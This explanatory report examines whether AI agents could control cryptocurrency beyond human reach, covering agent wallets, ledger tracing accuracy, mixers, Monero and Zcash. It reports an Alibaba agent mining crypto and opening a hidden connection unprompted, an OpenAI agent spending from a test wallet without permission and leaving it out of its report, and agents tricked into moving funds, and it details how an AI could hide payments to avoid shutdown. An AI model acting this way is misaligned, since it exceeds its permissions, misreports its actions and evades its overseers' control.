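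AIxbt, an agent that comments on cryptocurrency markets, lost 55.5 ether, then worth about $106,000, in March 2025. An intruder got into its operators' control panel and made the agent send the money. The operators said that the intruder had not tricked the AI model itself. They moved the agent to different servers, replaced its keys and suspended access to the panel. Nobody at AIxbt had approved the payment, but the operators evidently had enough control to lock the agent out of its old wallet and give it a new one, and the intruder had briefly had much the same control.

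An incident at the Chinese technology company Alibaba differed in that nobody had asked the agent to deal in cryptocurrency. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an AI agent called ROME, describes how the company's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from its training servers early one morning. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations for a blockchain and earn new coins.

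The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept coming, the researchers compared the alert times with the training records and found that they coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had diverted some of the graphics processors meant for its training to mining, and in another episode it had opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer. The task instructions did not ask for these actions, and the agent did not need them to complete the tasks.

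*Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for its results. Among the cases, this case is the best evidence that an AI agent might seek cryptocurrency unprompted, but it is weak evidence about ownership. The account omits how much the agent mined, which address the coins would have gone to and who had the key. Mined coins must go to some address, but an agent can copy one from a public example without having its key. Alibaba also owned the servers, so its staff could stop the mining.

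A smaller incident came to light in October 2026. According to Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, an OpenAI research agent with access to a test cryptocurrency wallet spent from it without permission and left the spending out of its report. A person who relies on an agent's own account of its spending may therefore miss a payment that the ledger would normally show to anyone who checked the address.

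### Wallets sold for agents

Commercial agent wallets are designed to let an AI agent make payments without controlling the money. They differ mainly in where they keep the private key.

Coinbase's agent wallets keep the private key in a trusted execution environment on Coinbase's own systems. The agent requests a payment and Coinbase's system signs it, so the agent never sees the key and cannot leak it. The owner can cap spending per transaction and per session, and Coinbase screens payments for links to crime. This is convenient for the owner, but it means a company can again refuse to sign.

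MetaMask, a maker of wallet software, offers a permission system that leaves the main key with the owner. For example, the owner might allow an agent to spend up to 10 tokens a day for a month. The agent signs with a separate key, and a smart contract rejects any payment outside the permission. The owner can cancel the permission without changing the main key or moving the rest of the money.

Amazon's cloud division takes a similar approach for business customers. It made its agent payment service generally available in August 2026 and has added limits on budget and time, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps as Study Finds Base Payments Cannot Verify* (2026). An agent using the service also depends on Amazon for the account it runs in.

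A developer can instead store a private key on the agent's server. The agent then has no limits unless the developer writes some, and revoking its access is awkward because the blockchain cannot cancel a key. The developer has to move the coins to a new address before the agent, or anyone else with a copy of the key, spends them.

The limits on commercial wallets are not completely reliable. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests in which spending limits approved by a human failed. Such a failure costs the owner money but does not make the agent independent, because the owner can still revoke its access.

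Agents are nevertheless getting more freedom to act. AISI examined more than 1,000 publicly available connectors that let AI models use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let the AI carry out transactions such as transfers and trades, rather than only read and analyse data. AISI counted the connectors developers offered and did not check how many people used them.

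To keep track of who is responsible for what agents do, *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends a "Know Your Agent" check, in which a firm finds out who owns or operates an agent, which model it uses, what its wallet may spend and how to revoke its authority. The firm has to repeat the check, since an agent may change its tools or switch to another model. The paper's most useful point is that an agent's ability to make a payment doesn't show that anyone authorized it to.

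*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, proposes that when an agent controls a wallet, whoever deploys it should be treated as the customer and pass the identity check. The company running the underlying service should monitor payments for money laundering, and the agent would count as an automated process with no legal duties. This would suit the products from Coinbase and Amazon, where a company can carry out these checks. It would be much less useful for an agent that generated its own key on a rented server, because that agent can transact on the blockchain without going through a firm.

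### Money that no human can reach

"An AI with a wallet" often refers to either of two arrangements. In the first, the AI operates a human's wallet. It may choose the payments, but a person or company can use or replace the key, withdraw permission or change the signing software. In the second, the AI holds funds that no human can reach. An AI can fall under the first arrangement even if humans rarely intervene. Lobstar Wilde, for example, needed nobody's approval for its payments but operated a wallet that its developer had provided.

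Truth Terminal, Lobstar Wilde, AIxbt and the commercial wallets all fall under the first arrangement. The Alibaba incident cannot be classified with confidence, since nobody has identified the wallet and there is no sign that the agent ever controlled any coins. None of these is a documented case of an AI holding funds beyond human reach.

TEE_HEE and Spore.fun, the sealed-hardware experiments from the previous section, came closer, although humans could still unplug TEE_HEE and patch Spore.fun. The experiments show that people are trying to build the second arrangement, but they don't establish that an AI has had lasting and exclusive control of money.

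Qu and colleagues describe a fuller version, in which each copy of an agent would have a private wallet and the original developer would neither control the copies nor share in their income. This is a design, and a developer who announced that it was running would have to prove that nobody had kept a copy of any key.

The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none exists. An Ethereum address looks the same whether a human or a program uses it, and an AI trying to avoid shutdown would have good reason to stay hidden. The known cases became public because their developers wanted attention, a loss was too large to hide, or a company's security system detected unusual activity. A small agent that quietly paid for one server would not be exposed in any of these ways. If it later stopped running, its remaining coins would look much like those of a person who had lost a key.

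Large balances are harder to overlook because tracing firms and amateur investigators watch big movements of coins, but these observers might still mistake an AI's wallet for that of a human trader or company. Even on networks where payments by agents are common, counting them shows little about who is behind them. EconoTimes describes a study of nearly 137 million payments, worth about $44 million in total, on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase launched. The researchers sorted the payments into categories but cautioned that their labels did not establish the intent behind the payments.

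## How accurately investigators can trace public ledgers

Investigators usually want to know who made the payments on a public ledger. Tracing firms first group addresses that seem to have the same owner (clustering), then identify that owner (attribution). Outsiders have rarely been able to check the results, because few people have reliable records of who owned which address.

### How clustering works

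Most of the research concerns Bitcoin, which tracks money differently from Ethereum. An Ethereum address has a single balance, much like a bank account, while a Bitcoin address holds a separate lump of bitcoin for each payment it has received, and the owner must spend each lump whole. To make a payment, the owner's wallet software picks enough lumps to cover it and lists them as the transaction's inputs. The outputs are the addresses that receive the money. If the inputs exceed the payment, the software sends the difference back to the owner as change, often to a new address.

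Users can create as many addresses as they like (*Shedding Light on Complex Bitcoin Mixer Transactions*, 2026), so one person's money may be spread across hundreds of them. Investigators most often group addresses using the multi-input heuristic, or "co-spend", a rule of thumb that assumes addresses spent together in one transaction have the same owner. They assume this because each input needs a signature made with its own address's private key.

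Suppose an AI agent has bitcoin at addresses A, B and C, and makes three payments:

| Payment | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 from A and 0.05 from B | 0.07 to a server company, 0.0099 to a new address, D |
| 2 | 0.02 from B and 0.04 from C | 0.055 to a data supplier, 0.0049 back to C |
| 3 | 0.0049 from C | 0.0048 to an exchange |

(The missing 0.0001 in each row is the network's fee.)

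Payment 1 links A to B, and payment 2 links B to C, so an analyst can put all three addresses in one cluster even though A and C never appear in the same transaction. Payment 3 connects the cluster to an exchange that has checked its customers' identities. If the police make a legal request for the name on the account that received the money, they have a lead on all three payments, even if the one to the server company was made years earlier.

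The exchange knows who received payment 3, but that person is the wallet's owner only if the owner was cashing out. If C was paying a freelancer who has an account there, the exchange will name the freelancer. When the wallet belongs to an AI, the name will always be that of a person who helped the AI, sold it something, or didn't know it was using their identity.

The same reasoning that joins A to C also spreads mistakes. When several people build a joint transaction, each signing for their own input, a simple clustering program will treat them as one owner. If B had taken part in such a transaction with a stranger, the stranger's whole cluster would merge with the agent's. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* (2019) warns that wrong clusters can lead to missed or false convictions. Researchers are still working on ways to catch these errors. *Refining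 Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses machine learning to describe each address by its place in the network of transactions, then looks for suspicious merges within the clusters.

Investigators can link Bitcoin addresses much more reliably when the addresses share a public key. Bitcoin has several address formats, and one public key can produce an address in more than one of them. A method called KeyLinker groups these addresses. According to *Quality over Quantity* (2026), it makes no false merges because the match is a cryptographic fact, although the match doesn't show who used the key.

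### Change and peel chains

In payment 1, address D probably belongs to the agent, because it was new and received an odd amount, while the server company received a round one. Guessing this way is called change detection. It can be wrong, since the server company might also create a new address for every invoice. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) notes that researchers lack data on which outputs really were change, and that many studies omit change detection.

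An owner who spends a single lump of bitcoin a little at a time creates a "peel chain". Suppose an agent receives 1 bitcoin and pays its host 0.01 a week. Each payment sends the remainder, called the change, to a new address, which holds about 0.99, then 0.98, and so on. The agent never spends from two addresses together, so the multi-input heuristic can't be used to link its addresses, and analysts have to identify the change every week. If they were right 95% of the time and their mistakes were independent, they would follow 20 payments without an error only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). They can probably do better in practice, because a long run of similar payments is itself a pattern, and a wrong turn may become obvious when the payments stop fitting it.

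These techniques matter less for the agents that exist now. The agent payments that Anchorage Digital counted were almost all in stablecoins, and on Ethereum and similar blockchains an ordinary payment comes from one address and produces no change. If an agent always pays from the same address, analysts don't need clustering, because its whole history is in one place. If it uses several addresses, they need other links, such as who sent each address the ether for its first fees. Accuracy figures for Bitcoin therefore don't apply directly to these agents.

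### How tracing firms name a cluster

A cluster of addresses doesn't identify anyone until somebody links it to a name. *When blockchain analytics meet the 'Daubert' test* (Schwinger, 2024) describes how this is done at Chainalysis, the largest tracing firm, whose main product for investigators is Reactor. One method is to do business with a service, such as a darknet market (a hidden website selling drugs and other illegal goods). An investigator who deposits a little bitcoin there learns one of the market's addresses, then uses clustering to find others.

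Chainalysis also writes rules for particular services. A large service tends to build all its transactions in the same way, so they share details such as the amount of data they contain or their "lock time", the earliest moment at which the blockchain will accept them. Analysts learn the pattern from test payments and then label every matching address as the service's. Other labels come from leaked data, court documents and the exchanges themselves. Chainalysis says its exchange customers send it thousands of their addresses a day.

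Tracing works best on services with many customers. An agent that sells something to the public has to give buyers an address, so an investigator can learn the address by making a purchase. An agent funded by a single donation that pays only one host gives investigators far less data. Copies of the same agent might share a transaction fingerprint, but everyone who uses the same wallet software might share it too.

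### Checking Chainalysis against seized records

When police seize an illegal service's servers, they may find records of the addresses it used. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared records from three seized services with Chainalysis's data. The researchers first interviewed investigators about how they trace cryptocurrency, then chose three measures based on those interviews: how far the two lists of addresses overlapped, how much of the money flow Chainalysis captured, and what role each address played in the service.

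Marrinan (2026), in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, gives the results by service:

| Service | Type | Addresses Chainalysis had found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | Mixer | 25% | 0.01% |
| Hansa Market | Darknet market | 79% | 0.15% |
| Wall Street Market | Darknet market | 95% | 0.11% |

False positives, meaning addresses that Chainalysis had wrongly assigned to a service, were very rare, so a Chainalysis label was good evidence that an address belonged to one of these services. A missing label was much weaker evidence that an address did not belong to one. If BestMixer had used 10,000 addresses, Chainalysis would have missed about 7,500 of them. Lubbertsen and colleagues therefore describe its data as a reliable lower bound.

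Lubbertsen and colleagues found that high coverage depended on attributing certain key addresses, so missing just a few can affect how well a service is traced. They also used data from a second tracing firm and concluded that the results are difficult to generalise.

Chainalysis advertises a "~0.01% false positive rate and 95% illicit address coverage", which it says is independently validated. In Marrinan's figures, Chainalysis did not achieve both rates for any of the three services. The 0.01% comes from BestMixer, where Chainalysis missed three quarters of the addresses, and the 95% comes from Wall Street Market, where the false positive rate was eleven times higher, though still low.

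Investigators also label more addresses over time. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) puts illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2023 at $46.1 billion, up from the $24.2 billion estimated for the same year in the previous report, largely because the firm had identified more of the organisations involved. The ledger keeps old payments, so a new label also applies to an address's past transactions. If an AI used the same addresses for years, investigators would have that long to label them.

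### The multi-input heuristic by itself

Chainalysis combines several methods, so its results don't show how well any one of them works. *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering* (Müller, Elsner and colleagues, 2026) tested the most widely used of these methods by itself. The researchers used reports that European cryptocurrency firms must file with the authorities to establish which addresses belonged to which firm, then scored the heuristic's clusters on nine measures.

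The heuristic looked good at first. Among the addresses that the firms had reported, it never put two firms in one cluster, and its recall was 0.71, meaning that it grouped together 71% of the pairs of addresses that belonged to the same firm.

But one large firm was responsible for much of that score. Counting pairs of addresses gives large firms far more weight than small ones. A firm with 100 addresses has 4,950 pairs, while one with 10,000 has about 50 million. A heuristic could therefore do well on the large firm, fail completely on dozens of small ones, and still get a respectable total. Müller and colleagues report near-complete failures for some firms.

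The results were also worse for whole clusters, including addresses that no firm had reported. Precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44. Roughly, most addresses in the clusters didn't belong to the firm in question, and the clusters contained less than half of the addresses that did. Some of the addresses counted as errors may have belonged to the firms but gone unreported, in which case the true precision would be higher. That seems unlikely to be the only problem, since incomplete reports would not explain why the heuristic failed to join addresses that the firms did report.

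The results differ greatly from those in *Ghost Clusters*, but the two studies tested different things. Chainalysis adds service-specific rules and outside information to the basic multi-input heuristic, and one of its employees has testified that the company is conservative about which addresses it joins. An investigator who runs the heuristic with free software shouldn't expect Chainalysis's error rates, and a court shouldn't assume them because the underlying method has the same name.

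### Were the seized services easy cases?

*Hazy Transparency* (2026), MEXC's repost of an article from the news site Blockhead, objects that Chainalysis may have studied the three services long before the researchers tested it on them. Testing a method on data its designers already had is called in-sample testing, and it usually makes the method look better than it is. A real investigation is out-of-sample because investigators are looking at a service that nobody has yet explained to them.

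The objection is plausible for Wall Street Market. Deuber, Ronge and Rückert (2022) note that cryptocurrency analysis played a key part in its seizure, so someone was studying its payments beforehand, and Chainalysis also did best on this service. The objection is less plausible for BestMixer, because Chainalysis would have found far more than a quarter of the addresses if it had simply copied the seized records into its product.

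The article also describes an out-of-sample test. The testers rewrote real transactions from ten of Tornado Cash's pools on Ethereum as Bitcoin-style joint transactions, then applied the multi-input heuristic. The false positive rate was at least 7% in every pool, and the heuristic missed at least 18% of the mixer's addresses. In four of the ten pools, both figures were above 50%.

These numbers are bad, but the testers admit that the test was "particularly brutal", because joint transactions break the assumption that the heuristic depends on. The test shows how badly the method can fail on services that use such transactions, but not how often investigators will encounter them. Investigators also may not know in advance whether a service is of this kind. The testers are not neutral, since they had contributed to a court brief arguing that Chainalysis's tools are sometimes inaccurate, but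 Chainalysis is not neutral either.

All these tests concern services with many users. This is a more serious gap for tracing an AI agent, which would more likely have a small private wallet. Records of who owns such wallets are very hard to obtain. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* reports that a 2015 study by Nick could test clustering on 37,585 users' wallets only because a security flaw in a program called BitcoinJ had exposed them.

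An AI agent's wallet could be harder or easier to trace than other wallets. A small wallet makes fewer transactions, so analysts have fewer links to follow and tracing firms have less reason to look. However, a 2016 study by Harrigan and Fretter, also summarised in *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations*, found that the multi-input heuristic works mainly because people reuse addresses and combine coins unnecessarily. An agent that pays every bill from one address would be easier to follow than most people. A capable agent that wanted to stay hidden might avoid these habits more consistently than a person would, but nobody has published a measurement of this.

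### The Bitcoin Fog case

The best-known legal challenge to clustering is *United States v. Sterlingov*. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov, a Russian-Swedish national, of running the mixer Bitcoin Fog and laundering $400 million through it, according to Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024). Experts from the FBI and Chainalysis used Reactor to trace hundreds of millions of dollars to the mixer, including millions that moved between it and darknet markets.

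Sterlingov's lawyers called Reactor "junk science", arguing that its methods had not been peer reviewed and that nobody had reported its false positive rate. In a 41-page report for the defence, an expert from CipherTrace, a rival tracing firm, called Chainalysis's attributions "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees tracing firms (Fortune, 2024). Mastercard, which owned CipherTrace, then withdrew the expert's testimony, writing to the court that the data the expert had relied on was "unverifiable and unauditable".

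Outsiders had trouble seeing how Reactor worked because the rules it uses to recognise particular services are commercial secrets. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, the prosecution gave the defence a more detailed account of those rules only after the court urged it to, and that account didn't exist when the government's experts wrote their reports.

Under US federal rules, a judge must decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. On 29 February 2024, Judge Randolph Moss ruled that Reactor "easily clears the threshold". Schwinger's summary covers the standard factors from *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. Both sides' experts had largely reproduced Reactor's results. Academics had widely accepted the multi-input heuristic, and even the CipherTrace expert called it "highly reliable" but thought the service-specific rules were "error-prone". Police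 and businesses relied on blockchain tracing, and many regarded Chainalysis as the industry standard.

The evidence on the remaining factor, the error rate, was thin. Chainalysis did not record how often Reactor was wrong. One government expert said she knew of no false positives. The judge also relied on a small test in which FBI agents sent money through Bitcoin Fog and worked out by hand that five addresses belonged to it. Reactor had identified four of them and missed the fifth.

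Five addresses are too few to establish a rate. Even a tool that found only half of a mixer's addresses would find at least four out of five about 19% of the time, if each find were independent. The test also can't measure false positives, because all five addresses belonged to Bitcoin Fog. The ruling was reasonable on the question before the court, whether the evidence was more likely than not to be reliable enough for a jury, but it did not measure accuracy. The *Ghost Clusters* study, published the following year, is much better evidence of accuracy.

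The jury found Sterlingov guilty on 12 March 2024, and he received a sentence of twelve and a half years, The Rage reports. In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the conviction. It found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

The decision leaves the 2024 ruling in place but doesn't settle how accurate Reactor is. index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory* reports that the hearing in May was mostly about whether prosecutors could bring the case in Washington. The forensic dispute concerned an FBI analysis of overlapping IP addresses (the numbers that identify connections to the internet), which is a different technique from clustering.

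### Following coins and naming their holder

Reactor showed that money had moved between darknet markets and Bitcoin Fog, but investigators needed other evidence to show that Sterlingov ran the mixer. Midpage's *United States v. Sterlingov* lists some of this evidence. Investigators traced the bitcoin that had paid for the mixer's web domain, examined the recovery details of a Google account, and found small test transactions from an account that Sterlingov held at Mt. Gox, an early exchange. They followed the ledger to companies whose customer records led them to Sterlingov.

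Tippe and Deckers (2025) examine several mixer cases in *Unmixing the Mix* and conclude that blockchain analysis alone has significant limits and that a service's technical infrastructure is often its weak point. For instance, the FBI located ChipMixer by finding the IP address of its hidden server.

A successful trace may be of little use when no company can identify who holds the coins. Alona Katz, who runs the cryptocurrency unit at the Brooklyn District Attorney's Office, told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that her team repeatedly traces money stolen from scam victims to businesses in Ukraine that swap cryptocurrency for cash. The team's tracing tools don't show which business received the money, who runs it or where it is, so recovering the money is almost impossible.

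Tracing a payment to a named person may not prove that they made it. In September 2026, prosecutors told a Manhattan jury that a cybersecurity consultant had stolen about $53 million from Uranium Finance, a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts. The defence replied that the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. AI agents make this argument more plausible, because a person who owns the wallet and the server might truthfully say that they neither ordered nor knew about a payment their agent made.

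### What a trace could reach if the holder is an AI

An AI has no legal identity for an investigator to find, but the investigator may not need one. Investigators usually identify criminals to arrest them or take their money, and there are other ways to stop a program.

The AI's host is the most useful thing for investigators to find. An agent has to keep paying for a computer, so its address will probably show regular payments to the same company or middleman. In the worked example, the first payment goes to a server company. If investigators can label the company's address, they can ask the company which machine the money paid for. That machine would give them clues about a human suspect, but it may be the only place where an AI is running, and the company can switch it off. Renting it under a false name would make little difference, because the company only needs to find the machine.

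A trace could also lead to other suppliers. If an agent uses another company's language model, that company can cut it off and may have logs of what the agent was trying to do. The ledger doesn't show whether the agent was writing a blog post or planning a fraud.

Investigators are more likely to find a human helper when the agent needs ordinary money. In the worked example, payment 3 led to an exchange customer, who might have launched the agent or might be an honest freelancer who did not know the client was an AI. Either could give investigators information, but only someone who has a copy of the key or controls the software that uses it could hand over the remaining coins.

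Investigators sometimes find a balance but not its owner. They can still flag the coins, most easily after a theft, because the victim knows where they went first and nobody has to infer who owns them. Exchanges and stablecoin issuers can then refuse or freeze the coins without knowing who holds them. This may be a bigger problem for an AI than losing its anonymity, since it has no reputation or liberty to lose and needs the money to keep running.

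The hardest case is an agent that rents sealed hardware through a decentralised network. Its payments may go to a smart contract that passes them on to the machine's owner, who may appear on the ledger only as another unlabelled address. Investigators would then have to identify the owner by the same methods, with the same chance of getting the result that Katz's team did. They would also have to act before the agent moved to another machine, and none of the accuracy studies measured how long a trace takes.

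## What mixers and privacy coins hide

Mixers and privacy coins are meant to break the trail that investigators follow on a public ledger. A mixer pools many users' coins, while a privacy coin has its own blockchain, with rules that hide senders, recipients or amounts. If these tools worked perfectly, an AI could earn or steal money at one address and pay for a rented server from another, and nothing on the ledger would connect the two.

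Mixers and privacy coins would not stop the server's owner from switching the AI off, so they matter most when an investigator starts by tracing the money, for example after a theft.

### Mixers that hold their customers' coins

Customers of a custodial mixer send their coins to an operator, who keeps a fee and pays them back with coins that other people deposited earlier. They have to trust the operator to pay them and not to keep or leak records of who sent what.

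BestMixer was a custodial mixer and one of the three seized services that researchers used to check Chainalysis's data. Dutch police tapped its servers at intervals from July 2018 until they took the service offline in May 2019. In *Mixed Signals*, Miedema, Lubbertsen and colleagues (2023) analysed the captured traffic, which covered 15,574 mixing transactions worth $45 million by at most 8,838 users.

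The traffic showed where each customer paid in and where BestMixer paid out, which is the connection customers were paying to hide. About 90% of the transactions also came with an IP address. Returning customers could enter a code so that BestMixer would not pay them with their own old coins, but the code also linked all their orders. Customers also received a signed "letter of guarantee" to prove that a deposit address was genuine, which created another record of the order.

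Many customers took few precautions. Only 61% of the transactions came through a connection that disguised the customer's IP address, and Miedema and colleagues found no sign that customers commonly tested the service with a small sum first.

Chainalysis had found only a quarter of BestMixer's addresses, but that hardly mattered while the tap was running, because the police could read the orders directly. An AI that used a custodial mixer would run the same risk as a person, and an IP address in the operator's records could lead to the machine running the AI.

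### How Tornado Cash replaces the operator

Tornado Cash, launched in 2019, uses smart contracts to mix funds. Each pool takes deposits of one fixed size, such as 1 ether or 100 ether (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025, *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*). Otherwise, observers could match a deposit of 37.2 ether to a later withdrawal of the same amount.

Before making a deposit, the user's software picks a random secret, *s*, and calculates two numbers from it. In slightly simplified form, these are

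C = H₁(s) and N = H₂(s),

where H₁ and H₂ are functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. The first number, C, is the commitment. The user sends it to the contract along with the coins, and the contract adds it to a public list of deposits. The second number, N, is the nullifier, which the user keeps private for now.

To withdraw, the user gives the contract N, a new address and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that the user knows a secret *s* for which H₁(s) is on the list and H₂(s) equals N, without revealing anything else. The contract checks the proof, makes sure that nobody has used N before, and sends the coins to the new address.

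The nullifier prevents users from withdrawing the same deposit twice. Since nobody can compute *s* from N, the nullifier doesn't reveal which commitment it belongs to. A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, so users often have a third party, called a relayer, submit the withdrawal for a small share of it.

No operator can steal coins from Tornado Cash or hand over a list of its customers, because the link between deposit and withdrawal never leaves the user's computer. The deposits and withdrawals are still public, so anyone can see that an address has used the mixer. This can be a problem even for an AI that earned its money honestly. Miedema and colleagues warn that compliance systems may class all money from a mixer without identity checks as illicit. Mixing would then give the AI's coins a taint they did not have before, meaning a traceable link to a flagged source.

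### Measuring the crowd

A withdrawal's anonymity set is the group of deposits that could have funded it. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (Huseynov, Shahzaib and colleagues, 2026) measures anonymity in bits. If each of *n* deposits is equally likely to be the source, an investigator's uncertainty is log₂ *n* bits. For 1,000 deposits that is about 10 bits, because the investigator would have to halve the list about ten times to get down to one.

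If other evidence connects 600 of those 1,000 deposits to other people's withdrawals, 400 candidates remain, or about 8.6 bits of anonymity. The remaining users have lost only 1.3 bits, so other people's mistakes do fairly limited harm, although a user's own mistake can remove all 10 bits.

Usually some deposits are more likely than others. The general formula is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that deposit *i* is the source. If timing makes one deposit 50% likely and the other 999 share the remaining 50% equally, the formula gives about 6 bits. That sounds like decent protection, but an investigator who guesses the obvious deposit will be right half the time.

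Large sums are harder to hide in a mixer than small ones. At $2,500 per ether, $10 million is 4,000 ether, which takes 40 deposits of 100 ether, the largest size the pool accepts. The deposits look alike, but few users make 40 of them. Suppose 1,000 people have used the pool and only four have deposited 4,000 ether or more. If 40 withdrawals pay a single bill, the investigator has four candidates instead of 1,000, and the uncertainty falls from about 10 bits to 2.

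An agent that only has to pay its own running costs can hide its payments more easily. The $168 a week in Qu and colleagues' example is less than one deposit in the 0.1-ether pool. An AI renting a large cluster of processors would be much more conspicuous.

### How many Tornado Cash withdrawals researchers can link

Cristodaro and colleagues collected Tornado Cash transactions on three blockchains up to August 2024 and tried to match withdrawals to deposits using three rules. The first links a withdrawal to a deposit if the same address made both. The second links them if the two addresses have ever paid each other directly. The third links each remaining deposit to the next unmatched withdrawal.

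These are the results for Ethereum, with the anonymity that each pool would have offered if every deposit had been equally likely:

| Pool | Deposits | Ideal anonymity | Same address | Direct payment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ether | 31,864 | 15.0 bits | 10% | 12% | 41% |
| 1 ether | 60,877 | 15.9 bits | 8% | 3% | 24% |
| 10 ether | 54,493 | 15.7 bits | 4% | 3% | 19% |
| 100 ether | 36,274 | 15.1 bits | 13% | 2% | 9% |

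(Percentages are shares of all withdrawals from the pool.)

Across the three blockchains, the first two rules linked between 5.1% and 12.6% of withdrawals. Adding the timing rule raised the share to as much as 34.7%, the figure for Ethereum and Polygon.

The lower range is much more believable. Withdrawing to the address that made the deposit is strong evidence of a single owner. A direct payment is weaker evidence, since people also pay their friends and suppliers, but Cristodaro and colleagues found far more of these payments than they found between randomly chosen addresses. The timing rule will match unrelated users in any busy pool, and Cristodaro and colleagues themselves call it speculative. They say in their abstract that statistical tests support the timing matches, but the test they describe in detail concerns direct payments.

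The ideal figures also overstate users' anonymity. Only 8,985 addresses had ever used the 100-ether pool, so the 36,274 deposits came from far fewer people.

All of these links come from users' habits rather than from breaking the cryptography, and an AI's habits might be better or worse. The first rule would not work on an agent that never reused an address, but the second still could if the agent moved money between its own wallets to cover a bill.

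### Monero

Monero, the largest privacy coin, was worth $6.32 billion in April 2026. It builds privacy into every ordinary payment, so its users do not have to join a separate pool. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) names the three main techniques: stealth addresses, RingCT and ring signatures.

Stealth addresses hide the recipient. For each payment, the sender's software derives a new one-time address from the recipient's published one, and only the recipient can recognise it. An investigator who knows the published address can't look up what it has received.

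RingCT hides the amount of a payment. The ledger contains commitments to the amounts instead of the amounts themselves, and a mathematical proof shows that the payment creates no extra coins.

Ring signatures obscure the sender. Each time someone spends a coin, the software lists it among 15 decoys, other coins from the ledger. The signature proves that the signer owns one of the 16 without showing which. If all 16 were equally likely, an observer would face 4 bits of uncertainty, far less than Tornado Cash offers in theory. But every further payment adds another ring, so after three payments in a row there are up to 16³ = 4,096 possible paths back.

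Researchers attack the rings by eliminating decoys. If other evidence shows that a coin was spent elsewhere, it must be a decoy in this ring. Eliminating it can make another ring solvable, which can in turn expose more decoys. Early studies narrowed down many senders this way, but Monero has since been upgraded, and *ART* (2025) reports that those attacks worked only on early versions. It finds that newer attacks have limited effect and usually need demanding conditions and a lot of computing power. Old success rates are therefore a poor guide to whether a payment made today can be traced.

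The rings still have a weakness because Monero's software picks decoys by age, based on how people spent coins in the currency's first three years. People now spend differently, so a coin whose age is common among real payments but rare among decoys is probably the real one. The Monero Project (2025) estimated that an attacker who exploits this has a 1 in 4.2 chance of picking the real coin, compared with 1 in 16 for a blind guess. That is a serious loss of privacy for a single payment, but the chance of guessing right on all of three payments would be only about 1 in 74 if the guesses were independent.

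Developers plan to replace the rings with FCMP++, which would let a spender prove that the coin is one of all those on the blockchain, instead of one of 16. The 1-in-4.2 estimate would then no longer apply to new payments, though the old rings would stay on the ledger. As of 20 October 2026, FCMP++ was not yet active and had no launch date, according to EconoTimes' *Monero's FCMP++ Privacy Plan Would Replace Ring Signatures*.

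Investigators can also try to trace payments through the network instead of the ledger. Every payment starts from a computer with an IP address, and some Monero users hide theirs with Tor, a network that relays traffic through volunteers' machines. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deanonymizing Monero Transactions in Tor Network*, linked payments sent over Tor to IP addresses without breaking either system's encryption. The attacker has to run many Monero computers as well as Tor relays, and the last step works only if the target's traffic enters Tor through one of those relays. In tests where it did, the method identified more than 91% of the machines and made no false matches.

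Tracing a transaction to an IP address is a lot of trouble for most investigators, and it reveals neither the amount nor the recipient. But the IP address may be enough to find an AI's host.

### Zcash

Zcash has transparent and shielded addresses. Transparent addresses work much like Bitcoin's, where everything is public. Shielded addresses belong to a pool that uses commitments, nullifiers and zero-knowledge proofs, as Tornado Cash does. Unlike Tornado Cash, the pool lets users hold any amount and pay each other inside it without withdrawing first.

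In principle, Zcash's shielded pool hides a sender better than Monero's rings, because the coin could be any of those in the pool instead of one of 16. But using the pool is optional, and *Pricing the Unprovable* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that entries and exits remain visible. Someone who puts in an unusual amount and takes the same amount out a day later gains little privacy. Researchers have tested Zcash's privacy using timing and amounts, together with address clustering.

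The amount of money in the pool matters too. Around June 2026, users withdrew a net 243,200 coins from Zcash's shielded pools, or 4.8% of the balance. That implies the pools held about 5 million coins.

They were leaving after news of a flaw in Orchard, one of the shielded pools. Taylor Hornby, a security engineer, found it on 29 May 2026 with help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, released the day before. In a private test, Hornby's program created unlimited counterfeit coins that nobody could have detected. The flaw had been there since the pool opened in May 2022. Developers disabled Orchard on 2 June and restored it with a fix the next day.

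In *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) think it unlikely that anyone had exploited the error, partly because expert cryptographers had missed it for years. But they concede that cryptography alone cannot prove that nobody did, because the secrecy that protects honest users would also hide a counterfeiter.

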